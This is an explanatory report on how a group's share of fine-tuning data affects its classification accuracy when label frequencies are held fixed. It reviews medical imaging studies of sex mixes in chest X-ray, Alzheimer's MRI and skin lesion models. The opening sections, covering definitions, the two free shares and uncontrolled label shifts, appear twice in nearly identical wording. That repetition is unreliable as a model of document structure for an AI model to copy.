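# How group proportions in fine-tuning data affect subgroup accuracy when label frequencies are held fixed

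## What does it mean to change group proportions while label frequencies stay fixed?

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained machine-learning model on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Pre-training, the first round, usually uses a very large collection of images or text and gives the model general-purpose features. Fine-tuning then adjusts all or some of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. *What is Fine-Tuning?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes the example of adapting a general language model to legal documents. A hospital might fine-tune an image model on a few thousand chest X-rays to detect fluid around the lungs.

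Such a dataset rarely contains every kind of patient or image in equal numbers, and the resulting classifier may be less accurate for the least common kinds. It is hard to tell from ordinary data whether raising their share would help, because changing a group's share usually also changes how common each label is, and that affects the classifier too. Holding label frequencies fixed is a way to separate the two effects.

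### Labels, groups and cells

A label is the answer attached to a training example. When there are two possible labels, positive examples show the condition of interest and negative examples do not. A label's frequency is the fraction of training examples that carry it.

A group, or subgroup, consists of the examples that share an attribute other than the label, such as sex, age band, scanner type or image background. A group's allocation is its share of a fixed-size training set. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) writes this as α = n_g / n, where n_g is the number of examples from the group and n is the total. Here, a group's base rate is the frequency of the positive label within that group.

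A class-group cell consists of the examples that share both a label and an attribute value. The photographs in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces often used to train classifiers for blond hair, fall into four such cells. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports 22,880 blond women, 1,387 blond men, 71,629 women who are not blond and 66,874 men who are not. The label frequency of "blond", its share of all the photographs, is 14.9%, but the base rate, its share within a group, is 24.2% for women and 2.0% for men. The paper, like much of the literature on robust classifiers, uses "group" to mean a cell, which can confuse readers from fairness research, where a group is usually all women or all men.

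### The two free shares

With two labels and two groups, A and B, a training set has four cell counts. Fixing the size of the dataset and the number of positives removes two degrees of freedom and leaves two. The natural way to express them is as p, group A's share among the positives, and q, its share among the negatives. If f is the label frequency of positives, everything else follows:

- A's allocation is α = f·p + (1 − f)·q.
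- A's base rate is f·p / α.

When p and q are equal, A's allocation is that same value and its base rate is f, the same as B's, so knowing the group gives no information about the label. Knowing the group does give information when p and q differ, as in CelebA, where men make up 5.7% of the blond faces and 48.3% of the others.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images, 500 per label, and group A supplies 250 of each. A group-mix change lowers p and q together, cutting A from 250 to 50 images in each label and replacing the removed images with images from B. A correlation change moves p and q in opposite directions, so that A supplies 450 of the positives and 50 of the negatives.

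| Training set | A positive / negative | B positive / negative | Label frequency | A's share | A's base rate | B's base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 250 / 250 | 250 / 250 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Group-mix change | 50 / 50 | 450 / 450 | 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Correlation change | 450 / 50 | 50 / 450 | 50% | 50% | 90% | 10% |

The label frequency is the same in all three rows. The group-mix change cuts A's share to a fifth without changing its base rate, while the correlation change keeps A's share fixed but makes membership of A strongly predictive of the label. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows that if the labels are balanced and a fraction ρ of the examples have a group that matches their label, the correlation between group and label is 2ρ − 1. After the correlation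 change, 900 of the 1,000 images match (A with positive, B with negative), so the correlation is 0.8, compared with zero after the group-mix change.

Many datasets lie between these two cases. Suppose A supplies 50 positives but keeps its 250 negatives. The overall label counts don't change, but A's share drops to 30% and its base rate to about 17%, while B's base rate rises to 64%. If A's accuracy then falls, the cause could be its smaller share, the new correlation between group and label, or both. Isolating the effect of a group's share therefore requires more than matched label counts.

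*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) draws much the same distinctions under other names. Its "attribute imbalance" corresponds to an uneven group mix, its "spurious correlations" to a gap between p and q that does not hold in the test data, and its "class imbalance" to uneven label frequencies. A fourth type, "attribute generalization", covers attribute values that are missing from training, as happens when a share reaches zero. Six of the 12 real datasets it classifies combine at least two of the four types. This is partly why comparing existing datasets reveals little about the effect of the group mix alone, and why the more informative studies construct their training sets deliberately.

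### What happens without the control

Changing group proportions can easily change the label frequency too. In MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays, 26% of the frontal views but only 16% of the lateral (side) views are positive for pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, according to *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025).

A random sample of 1,000 images, half from each view, contains about 210 positives. With 900 frontal and 100 lateral images, the number rises to about 250. Going from all lateral to all frontal raises it from 160 to 260, an increase of more than 60%. A classifier that has seen more positives tends to give every image a higher score, so its errors can change for both views for reasons unrelated to what it has learned about either. Alloula and colleagues, who vary the views this way in their experiments, acknowledge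 that changing the proportions of such groups also changes the label frequency.

How much a change in group proportions shifts label frequencies depends on the attribute. In the same dataset, English-speaking and other patients both have a base rate of 22%, so an experimenter can exchange one for the other with almost no effect on the labels. Images from portable scanners are positive 35% of the time, compared with 11% for fixed scanners, so the confounding is severe for scanner type.

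The label frequency is a weighted average of the two base rates:

f = α·(base rate of A) + (1 − α)·(base rate of B)

If the base rates differ and stay at their natural values, only one allocation produces a given label frequency. With rates of 26% and 16%, for instance, a label frequency of 22.5% requires frontal views to make up exactly 65% of the data. To change that share without changing the label frequency, an experimenter has to change at least one base rate. The clean solution is to give both groups the same base rate at every allocation, but the training set then no longer resembles the clinic's patients.

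Holding label frequencies fixed also reduces the amount of usable data. CelebA contains 68,261 images of men, but only 1,387 of the men are blond, so an all-male training set that keeps the original 14.9% of blond faces can hold only about 9,300 images. I suspect this is much of the reason researchers often let label frequencies change when they change group proportions.

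## What does it mean to change group proportions while label frequencies stay fixed?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained machine-learning model on a smaller dataset for a particular task. The first round, called pre-training, usually runs on a very large collection of images or text and gives the model general-purpose features. Fine-tuning then adjusts some or all of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. *What is Fine-Tuning?*, a Stanford HAI glossary entry, includes the example of a general language model adapted to legal documents. A hospital might likewise fine-tune an image model on a few thousand chest X-rays to detect fluid around the lungs.

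Such a dataset rarely contains every kind of patient or image in equal numbers, and the resulting classifier may be less accurate for the rarer kinds. Raising their share is the obvious remedy, but it is hard to tell from ordinary data whether this works, because changing a group's share usually also changes how common each answer is, which also affects the classifier. Holding the frequency of each answer fixed is a way to separate the two effects.

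### Labels, groups and cells

A label is the answer attached to a training example. When there are two labels, examples that show the condition of interest are positive and the rest are negative. A label's frequency is the fraction of training examples that carry it.

A group, or subgroup, consists of examples that share an attribute other than the label, such as sex, age band, scanner type or image background. A group's allocation is the fraction of a fixed-size training set that comes from that group. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) write this in *Representation Matters* as α = n_g / n, where n_g is the number of examples from the group and n is the total. In this report, a group's base rate is the frequency of the positive label within that group.

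A class-group cell consists of the examples that share both a label and an attribute value. CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces that researchers often use to train classifiers for blond hair, has four such cells when the attribute is gender. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, count 22,880 blond women, 1,387 blond men, 71,629 women who are not blond and 66,874 men who are not. The label frequency of "blond" is 14.9%, but the base rate is 24.2% among women and 2.0% among men. Like much of the literature on robust classifiers, Idrissi and colleagues call each cell a "group", which can confuse readers from fairness research, where a group is usually all women or all men.

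### The two free shares

With two labels and two groups, A and B, a training set has four cell counts. Fixing the size of the dataset and the number of positives leaves two of them free. A convenient way to express the remaining freedom is as p, group A's share among the positives, and q, its share among the negatives. If f is the frequency of the positive label, everything else follows:

- A's allocation is α = f·p + (1 − f)·q.
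- A's base rate is f·p / α.

When p and q are equal, A's allocation is that common value and its base rate is f, the same as B's, so knowing the group gives no information about the label. Knowing the group does give information when p and q differ, as in CelebA, where men make up 5.7% of the blond faces and 48.3% of the others.

In a dataset of 1,000 images with 500 per label, suppose group A supplies 250 images for each label and group B supplies the rest. A group-mix change could reduce A to 50 images per label and replace the other 200 with images from B, which lowers A's share of both labels equally. A correlation change makes A's share differ between the labels, for example by moving A from 250 images in each to 450 positives and 50 negatives.

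| Training set | A positive / negative | B positive / negative | Label frequency | A's share | A's base rate | B's base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 250 / 250 | 250 / 250 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Group-mix change | 50 / 50 | 450 / 450 | 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Correlation change | 450 / 50 | 50 / 450 | 50% | 50% | 90% | 10% |

The group-mix change cuts A's share to a fifth of what it was without changing A's base rate. The correlation change keeps A's share the same but makes membership in A strongly predictive of the label. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows that if the labels are balanced and a fraction ρ of the examples have a group that matches their label, the correlation between group and label is 2ρ − 1. After the correlation change, 900 of the 1,000 images match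 (A with positive, B with negative), so the correlation is 0.8. After the group-mix change, it is zero.

Many datasets lie between these two cases. Suppose A supplies 50 positives but keeps its 250 negatives. The label counts still match the starting point, but A's share has dropped to 30% and its base rate to about 17%, while B's base rate has risen to 64%. If A's accuracy then falls, either the smaller share or the new correlation between group and label could have caused it, so matching label counts is necessary but not sufficient to isolate the effect of a group's share.

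*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) draws much the same distinctions under other names. Its "attribute imbalance" corresponds to an uneven group mix, its "spurious correlations" to a gap between p and q that does not hold in the test data, and its "class imbalance" to uneven label frequencies. A fourth type, "attribute generalization", covers attribute values that are missing from training, as when a group's share reaches zero. Six of the 12 datasets it classifies combine at least two of the four types. Comparisons between existing datasets are therefore weak evidence about the effect of the group mix alone, and the more informative studies construct their training sets deliberately.

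### What happens without the control

In MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays, changing the proportions of frontal and lateral (side) views can also change the label frequency. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that 26% of the frontal views but only 16% of the lateral views are positive for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs.

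A random sample of 1,000 images, half from each view, would contain about 210 positives. With 900 frontal and 100 lateral images, it would contain about 250. The number ranges from 160 if all the images are lateral to 260 if all are frontal. As Yang and colleagues explain, a classifier's predictions lean towards the labels that are common in training, so its errors on both views can change for reasons unrelated to what it has learned about either. Alloula and colleagues vary the views in this way in their experiments, and acknowledge that reallocating such groups also changes the label frequency.

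How much a change in group proportions shifts label frequencies depends on the attribute. In the same dataset, English-speaking and other patients both have a base rate of 22%, so an experimenter can exchange one for the other with almost no effect on label frequencies. But 35% of images from portable scanners are positive, compared with 11% from fixed scanners, so changing the mix of scanners severely confounds group proportions with label frequencies.

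Some algebra shows why there is no easy way out. The label frequency is a weighted average of the two base rates:

f = α·(base rate of A) + (1 − α)·(base rate of B)

If the base rates differ and both stay at their natural values, only one allocation produces a given label frequency. With rates of 26% and 16%, a label frequency of 22.5% requires frontal views to make up 65% of the data. To change that share while keeping the label frequency fixed, an experimenter has to alter at least one base rate. The clean solution is to give both groups the same base rate at every allocation, but the training set then no longer resembles the clinic's patients.

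Holding label frequencies fixed also reduces the amount of usable data. CelebA contains 68,261 images of men, but an all-male training set that keeps the original 14.9% share of blond faces can use only about 9,300 of them, because only 1,387 show blond men.

### Why the total must stay fixed too

If the experimenter deletes 200 images of A from each label in the 1,000-image dataset without replacing them, the label frequency and both base rates stay at 50%, and A's share falls to 17%. But only 600 images remain, so A's accuracy may fall because the model has seen fewer images of A or because it has seen 40% fewer images overall. Rolf and colleagues model a group's error as a function of both the number of examples from that group, n_g, and the total number of examples, n, since examples from other groups can also improve its predictions.

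Fixing the total number of images removes the second cause. Researchers replace each removed image of group A with an image of group B that has the same label, then measure how much accuracy on group A falls. If images of B are just as useful for classifying A, accuracy doesn't fall, however small A's share becomes. The result applies only to the dataset size tested, because 10% of 1,000 images is 100 examples, while 10% of 100,000 is 10,000, which may be plenty.

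An experiment on group proportions has to control the label frequency, the base rates within groups and the size of the dataset. All three are easy to control when the training data has only one label. *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* studies models that learn only from healthy chest X-rays and then flag whatever looks unusual. Because every training image had the same label, the researchers could vary a group's share from 0% to 100% at constant dataset size without changing any label frequency. This design doesn't work for ordinary classifiers because they need training examples of both labels.

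### Collecting, resampling and reweighting

A developer who wants group A to count for more can collect new examples of it, resample the existing ones or reweight them.

Collecting adds distinct images, which provide new information about A. Rolf and colleagues formalize this by drawing each group's examples from that group's own population, so the examples have its natural base rate. Collecting by group alone therefore shifts the label frequency whenever base rates differ between groups.

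Resampling changes group proportions using only the existing data. In subsampling, the developer discards examples from the larger groups or cells until the sizes match. Cutting all four CelebA cells to the size of the smallest leaves 5,548 of 162,770 images and raises the frequency of "blond" from 15% to 50%. Because dataset size and label frequency change along with men's share, an improvement for blond men after such balancing cannot count as evidence about men's share alone. The developer can instead draw examples of the smaller group more often during training. This repeats images without adding new ones, so it belongs with reweighting.

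Reweighting changes how much each example counts in training without changing the dataset. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all examples, where the loss is a penalty for wrong or unconfident predictions. Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by its group's target share divided by the group's actual share. If A supplies 100 of 1,000 images and the target is an even split, each image of A gets a weight of 5 and each image of B a weight of about 0.56. Each group then has the same total weight as 500 unweighted images, but A's weight still comes from only 100 distinct images. Rolf and colleagues point out that large weights make the estimate of the loss noisy for this reason. Weighting by group also changes the effective label frequencies when the groups' base rates differ. For example, doubling the weight of every frontal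 X-ray raises the effective frequency of pleural effusion, just as adding frontal X-rays would. To avoid this, the developer has to set a weight for each combination of group and label.

### Measures of accuracy

Base rates in the test set can distort a comparison as much as those in the training set. A classifier typically outputs a score and labels an image positive when the score reaches a decision threshold. Its sensitivity is the fraction of positive images it labels positive, and its specificity is the fraction of negative images it labels negative. Most studies of group proportions use measures based on these two.

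| Measure | Definition | Depends on base rates in the test set? |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup accuracy | Fraction of a group's test examples that the classifier gets right | Yes |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of sensitivity and specificity, here within one group | No |
| AUC | Chance that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative | No |
| Worst-group accuracy | Lowest accuracy over all class-group cells | No |
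| Gap between groups | Difference between two groups on one of the measures | Only if the measure does |

Plain accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the base rate. If a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for both groups, and the base rate in the test set is 90% for A and 10% for B, its accuracy is 88% on A and 72% on B. The 16-point gap comes entirely from the difference in base rates, and balanced accuracy is 80% for both groups. *Mind your prevalence!* (Guesné, Hanser and colleagues, 2024) shows that balanced accuracy equals the accuracy the classifier would have on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives. It also gives an example where sensitivity and specificity both fall from one test set to another while accuracy rises, only because the base rates differ.

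AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold because it depends only on how a classifier ranks cases. It is 0.5 for a classifier that cannot tell the labels apart and 1 for a perfect ranking. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, note that dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave AUC unchanged, even though no patient would then reach the threshold for treatment. Similarly, if a smaller share in training lowers all of a group's scores, its AUC can stay level while its sensitivity at the common threshold falls sharply. The area under the precision-recall curve, a related measure, is a poor substitute. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that its formula contains the label frequency,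 and prove that using this measure to choose models can favour the group with the higher base rate.

Worst-group accuracy avoids the base-rate problem because each cell contains a single label, so a cell's accuracy is the sensitivity or specificity within one group. Worst-group accuracy is less reliable when cells are small. In a cell with 50 test images, each image accounts for two percentage points of accuracy.

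The "no" entries in the table assume that the images within each label stay alike when the base rate changes, which is often untrue of real groups. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) evaluated a "no finding" classifier on MIMIC-CXR, with a threshold set for an overall false positive rate (one minus specificity) of 20%. The rate was 25% for Black patients and 19% for White patients. Resampling the test set to balance race, age and disease frequency changed these rates to 21% and 20%, while AUC barely moved. Much of the apparent disparity came from the test set's composition, but because the resampling changed several things at once, we can't tell how much was due to base rates.

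A sound comparison of training mixes therefore uses the same test set for every mix. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) describes such a design, with a balanced test set. Even then, the comparison should report each group's accuracy along with the gap between them, because the gap can narrow either when the weaker group improves or when the stronger one gets worse.

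## Does a group lose accuracy when its share falls and the labels are matched?

Suppose researchers train the same network on several mixes of men and women and plot its accuracy for each sex against women's share of the data. The slope of each line shows the share effect, which is how much a sex's accuracy changes as its own share changes. The distance between the lines at equal shares is the remaining gap. Either can exist without the other. In an invented example, women's AUC is 0.74 when the training set contains no women and 0.80 when it is half or all women, while men's AUC is 0.86 when it is half women. Leaving women out lowers their AUC by 0.06 compared with giving them half the data, but even with half the data their AUC is 0.06 below men's.

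Observational comparisons cannot separate the effect of a group's share from a gap that would exist at any share. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that an image classifier performed better for men than for women on three public X-ray collections, and links poor subgroup results to under-representation in the training data. Men supply most of the images in at least two of those collections, CheXpert and NIH ChestX-ray14. But the sex mix never changed, so women's lower scores could come from their smaller share, from a gap unrelated to share, or from both.

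### Chest X-rays with matched case counts

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, set the share of training images that came from women at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They fine-tuned all the weights of DenseNet-121, an image-classification network pre-trained on ImageNet photographs, on chest X-rays labelled for 14 diseases. The main experiments used the NIH collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, and the team repeated the comparison on CheXpert and with two other network designs. Every split contained 48,568 images for NIH and 27,147 for CheXpert. The team ran each experiment on 20 random splits and measured AUC separately for men and women.

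The male and female image sets contained the same number of cases of each disease, so swapping men for women changed the group mix for each disease while label frequency, base rates and dataset size stayed fixed. The matching is slightly imperfect because an X-ray can carry several labels, and equal counts of each disease do not guarantee equal counts of each combination of diseases.

Networks trained only on men did consistently worse on women than networks trained only on women, and the same was true with the sexes swapped. Even when a sex supplied 25% of the images, its average AUC across all the diseases was significantly lower than after balanced training. But raising its share from 50% to 100% brought no significant gain.

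A group's accuracy therefore falls little at first as its share shrinks, then more steeply. When an all-female training set becomes half male, it loses half its images of women, but women's AUC barely changes, presumably because the network can learn most of what it needs to read women's X-rays from men's. If the number of women is halved again, the images of men no longer make up for the loss as well. The next section covers curves fitted to error against group size, which describe this pattern mathematically.

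The direction of the effect is better established than its size, because the article's text gives significance levels but no AUC differences. The 20 splits draw on the same pool of patients, so a test that treats them as independent will overstate the certainty of the result. The lack of a significant gain between 50% and 100% also does not rule out a small one.

### The gap that remains at equal shares

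The same experiment also gave evidence that balanced training data does not guarantee equal accuracy. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Slicing Through Bias* that Larrazabal and colleagues' networks were better on men for some diseases and on women for others, and that these gaps, some of them large, persisted when the training sets were sex-balanced.

In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on NIH and CheXpert training sets in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the images were of women. They kept the training-set size fixed and trained a separate classifier for each disease on ten random splits. Within each split, they tested every mix on the same images, half of which were of women.

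Weng and colleagues sampled images differently from the earlier study. Some patients in these collections have a single X-ray and others have dozens (up to 89 in CheXpert and 184 in NIH), so a few very sick people can dominate training. The researchers kept one image per patient, choosing one that showed the disease if available. They also let disease prevalence differ between the sexes, to keep the data realistic.

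Weng and colleagues found that, for most combinations of disease and dataset, the sex in the majority did not always come out ahead, so the training mix could not be the only cause of unequal performance. For pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in the NIH data, the network performed better on men at every mix, even when it had trained only on women. In CheXpert, women stayed ahead instead. The mix still affected performance, strongly for some diseases.

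One proposed explanation was that breast tissue obscures parts of the lungs and degrades the image. Weng and colleagues tested this by cropping out the lower two fifths of every X-ray, leaving only the area above the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. The reversal between datasets also counts against this explanation, since anatomy does not change between hospitals. Weng and colleagues also trained pneumothorax classifiers on one dataset, with equal shares of each sex, and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only on the NIH test images, regardless of the training dataset.

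The looser control of prevalence is a poor explanation for the gap at equal shares. If a network learned to raise all men's scores because men in its training data had the disease more often, men's AUC would not change. The looser control does weaken the measurement of share effects, because the number of cases changes with the sex mix.

Olesen and colleagues found a better explanation in how collapsed lungs are treated. Doctors insert a drainage tube through the chest wall, so the tube is visible in many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax. The researchers trained classifiers on equal numbers of men and women, and the classifiers gave consistently higher confidence scores for pneumothorax when a tube was present, whether or not the patient had the condition.

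The frequency of drains differs between men and women. Among NIH patients with pneumothorax, 49.5% of the men and 42.8% of the women had a drain, so the classifier has more easy cases among men. In CheXpert, the rates among patients with pneumothorax are almost identical, but 23.0% of the men without it had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women, which makes false alarms more likely for men. These differences are consistent with the direction of the reversal that Weng and colleagues observed. On a CheXpert test set with the natural distribution of drains, the difference in AUC between the sexes was significant (p < 0.001), but it was no longer significant (p > 0.1) after the researchers equalised the frequency of drains in men and women.

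The CheXpert check rests on only 972 annotated images, and some of the annotators were not radiologists. The same check is impossible on the NIH collection, which has no drain annotations for patients without pneumothorax. Still, the evidence shows how a gap can remain however the sex shares are adjusted, because balancing equalises the number of men and women with pneumothorax but does not change the proportion of each who have a drain.

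Accuracy can differ between groups even when their shares and labels are matched. In *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023) selected 432 people from ADNI, a long-running North American study of Alzheimer's disease. They matched women and men within each five-year age band and diagnosis, so both sexes had the same number of patients and healthy controls. Over 50 trained networks, balanced accuracy averaged 87.6% for women and 79.1% for men, and AUC was 0.950 for women and 0.862 for men. The women's ROC curve lay above the men's throughout, so no choice of decision thresholds could have made the sexes equal without lowering accuracy for women.

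Two of three clinical measures showed no sex difference in severity among the patients. The third showed a weak difference in six of the ten dataset splits, suggesting more severe disease in men, which should have made them easier to diagnose. Klingenberg and colleagues suggest that Alzheimer's may look more varied in men's brains, or that healthy men more often have disease-related changes without symptoms. They could not measure how each sex's share of the training data affected accuracy, because training on one sex at a time halved the dataset and reduced accuracy too much.

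More recent work on chest X-rays suggests that AUC may not reveal many of these gaps. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) evaluated up to 117 models per dataset. No model had a significant sex difference in AUC on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, NIH or VinDr-CXR, but 8 of 54 did on PadChest. When both sexes shared a decision threshold, however, false positive rates differed significantly between them in 93 of 117 models on MIMIC-CXR, 55 of 117 on CheXpert, 46 of 54 on PadChest and none of the 54 on NIH. The non-significant AUC results also don't rule out smaller differences, because in one of the paper's stratified analyses a mean sex difference in AUC typically had to reach about 0.035 to count as significant.

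Averages over diseases can hide gaps as well. *CLARiTy* (2025), which introduces a chest X-ray model, reports an average AUC of 0.809 for men and 0.806 for women on the official NIH test set, and 0.825 and 0.824 for a second version. These similar averages are compatible with the findings of Weng and colleagues, because a lead for men in one disease and for women in another would cancel out. Both of these recent results compare the sexes rather than training mixes, so they don't show how a group's share of the training data affects its accuracy.

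### Experiments that found little or no loss

In *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022) considered the effect found by Larrazabal and colleagues slight, and tested whether sex imbalance had an effect in COVID-19 screening. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained network on 700 COVID-19 images from 700 patients and 700 other images, using eleven sex mixes from all women to all men in steps of 10%. The other images showed normal lungs, pneumonia or a mix of the two. Mean accuracy ranged from 97.6% to 98.4% against normal lungs, from 97.2% to 98.9% against pneumonia and from 97.0% to 98.6% against both, with no clear trend. They concluded that sex did not bias the system.

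The experiment held label frequency at 50% but did not isolate the effect of sex shares, because sex predicted the label at every mix except the balanced one. Only the sex mix of the COVID-19 images changed, while the other 700 images stayed half male and half female. When all the COVID-19 images were of men, two thirds of the men in the dataset had COVID-19 and none of the women did. Men's share of the whole dataset ranged only from 25% to 75%.

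The accuracy figures also pool men and women, so a loss for one sex could offset a gain for the other. Each experiment divided its own 1,400 images into training, validation and test sets, so the test mix apparently changed with the training mix. A network trained without COVID-19 images of men would then rarely, if ever, have been tested on one. The task may also have been unable to reveal a sex effect, because the COVID-19 images came from one hospital group and all the others from a different collection, and a network can score very highly by telling the two sources apart. Accuracy was near 98%, which left little room for sex to affect it.

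Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022) studied Alzheimer's detection in *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*. They drew training and validation sets of 379 people from ADNI, with women making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Each person contributed one scan, and 34.1% of the people had Alzheimer's whatever the proportion of women. Each of the five test sets had 25 people in every combination of sex and diagnosis.

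The researchers compared logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, with a convolutional network. The logistic regression used age and three brain volumes, and its performance did not depend on the sex mix. The network learned its own features from the full 3D scan. As the share of men fell, its results tended to improve for both men and women.

The improvement was significant in three comparisons, all on a separate test of predicting whether people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's, which neither model had been trained to do. On that test, a larger share of women raised AUC for men and accuracy for both sexes. No slope was significant on the original task of telling patients from healthy people. The network was small, with 337,000 adjustable weights, and Petersen and colleagues describe no pre-training, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuned models.

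Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection*, replicated the design with a pre-trained model. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on smartphone photographs of skin lesions from Brazil, using the same five sex mixes and test sets of 104 patients, again with equal numbers in every combination of sex and diagnosis. After correction for multiple comparisons, the share of each sex in the training data had no significant effect. The model still performed better on men, with an average AUC of 0.758 versus 0.716 for women and accuracy of 68.7% versus 65.0%, and both differences were significant.

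Pedersen and colleagues' claim that the network is robust to the sex mix seems too strong. The dataset had only 1,179 lesions after cleaning, and for computational reasons they tested the network on just two of the five test sets, each with 52 women. Accuracy for women rose with their share of the training data, but the uncorrected p-value of 0.04 did not meet the corrected threshold of 0.006. An experiment this small could easily miss a loss of a few percentage points.

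Removing one group from the training data can also do more harm than removing the other. In *Evaluating the impact of sex bias on AI models in musculoskeletal ultrasound* (2025), classifiers of fluid-distended knee joints did worse after training on men alone than after training on women alone or on balanced data. The female-trained models were more accurate and sensitive overall, although their specificity fell on images of men. These results are evidence about sex shares only to the extent that the training sets had matching proportions of distended joints.

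### Tasks without a class label

Some medical models output a measurement or an outline instead of a diagnosis, which avoids most of the difficulty with label frequencies. *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* examines models that estimate how far a person's brain measurements depart from what is normal. Compared with training on equal numbers of men and women, a ratio of four to one raised the error slightly (standardised coefficients of 0.031 when women were the majority and 0.046 when men were), and ten to one raised it more (0.089 and 0.083). Errors tended to be lower for people of the over-represented sex, and the difference grew with the imbalance. The effect is in the same direction as in the matched chest X-ray experiment and equally gradual.

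In segmentation, a model outlines organs or other structures in a scan. Every heart scan contains the same chambers, so replacing a man's scan with a woman's does not change the number of positive cases, though it may slightly change how much of the image each chamber fills. *A systematic study of race and sex bias* (2022) trained heart-segmentation networks at different levels of sex and race imbalance, using MRI scans of 1,761 people without cardiovascular disease from the UK Biobank. The experts who drew the reference outlines did not know anyone's sex or race. The study found significant bias in two experiments on race but not in its sex experiment, so the null result for sex is not evidence that group shares never matter in this task.

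*A Study of Demographic Bias in CNN-based Brain MR Segmentation* (2022) used a more controlled design to study the segmentation of brain structures. Each training set had 140 people, with varying proportions of men and women, and the researchers controlled for age, diagnosis, scanner manufacturer and magnetic field strength. They included only white participants so that race would not confound the comparison. They evaluated every model on the same 185 men and 185 women.

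Segmentation gaps between men and women need careful interpretation because the usual score, the Dice coefficient, favours larger organs. It is twice the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, divided by their combined size, so a 1 mm error lowers the score more for a small organ. Häntze, Buser and colleagues (2025), in *Sex-based Bias Inherent in the Dice Similarity Coefficient*, applied identical artificial errors to organ outlines from 25 men and 25 women. For small structures, women's scores were lower on average by about 0.03 with a 1 mm error and 0.06 with a 3 mm error, while the lungs and liver showed almost no difference. Häntze and colleagues list the brain segmentation study among those that found higher Dice scores for men, and part of such a gap could come from the score itself. This problem has much less influence on estimates of how women's share of the training data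 affects accuracy, because they compare scores for the same women's organs under different training mixes.

### Do the controls explain the disagreements?

The five classification studies that swept the sex mix controlled different things.

| Study | Label frequency | Base rates by sex | Images per patient | Training-set size | Effect of a smaller share on that sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larrazabal and colleagues | Fixed for each disease | Equal | No limit | Fixed | Lower AUC at 25% |
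| Weng and colleagues | Moves with the mix | Differ | One | Fixed | Lower AUC in some diseases |
| Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues | Fixed at 50% | Differ, except at the balanced mix | One for COVID-19 cases | Fixed | Unknown, sexes pooled |
| Petersen and colleagues | Fixed at 34.1% | 34.1% in the single-sex sets | One | Fixed | None for logistic regression; men improved with the network |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 45.4% non-cancerous after resampling | Not reported | One per lesion | Not reported | None significant |

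The results of the two large chest X-ray studies differ less than their abstracts suggest. In both, a sex's share affected its AUC, and gaps remained at equal shares. Weng and colleagues tested only three mixes, so their results cannot show where between 0% and 50% the loss begins. But they used one image per patient, which avoids a weakness in the earlier design. The NIH collection averages 3.6 images per patient, and repeated scans of one person add less information than scans of new people. A sex that supplies 25% of the images may therefore supply fewer distinct examples than that share suggests, and the point at which its AUC starts to fall may depend on how many patients the images come from.

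The COVID-19 result is weak evidence against an effect of group share on accuracy, because sex could predict the label and the study reported accuracy only for both sexes combined. The skin-lesion study was better designed, but its result is too imprecise to be strong evidence either way.

That leaves the Alzheimer's network as the real exception. Men did better with fewer men in the training data, even though label frequency, dataset size and scans per person were all fixed. This may be due to chance, because only about 300 people remained for training after the validation set was removed, and the significant results came from networks that shared much of their training data. Petersen and colleagues also suggest that women may receive an Alzheimer's diagnosis at an earlier stage of the underlying brain disease. Their scans would then contain subtler signs, which may be more useful for training.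 This would be consistent with the gains appearing on people with mild cognitive impairment, whose disease is less advanced.

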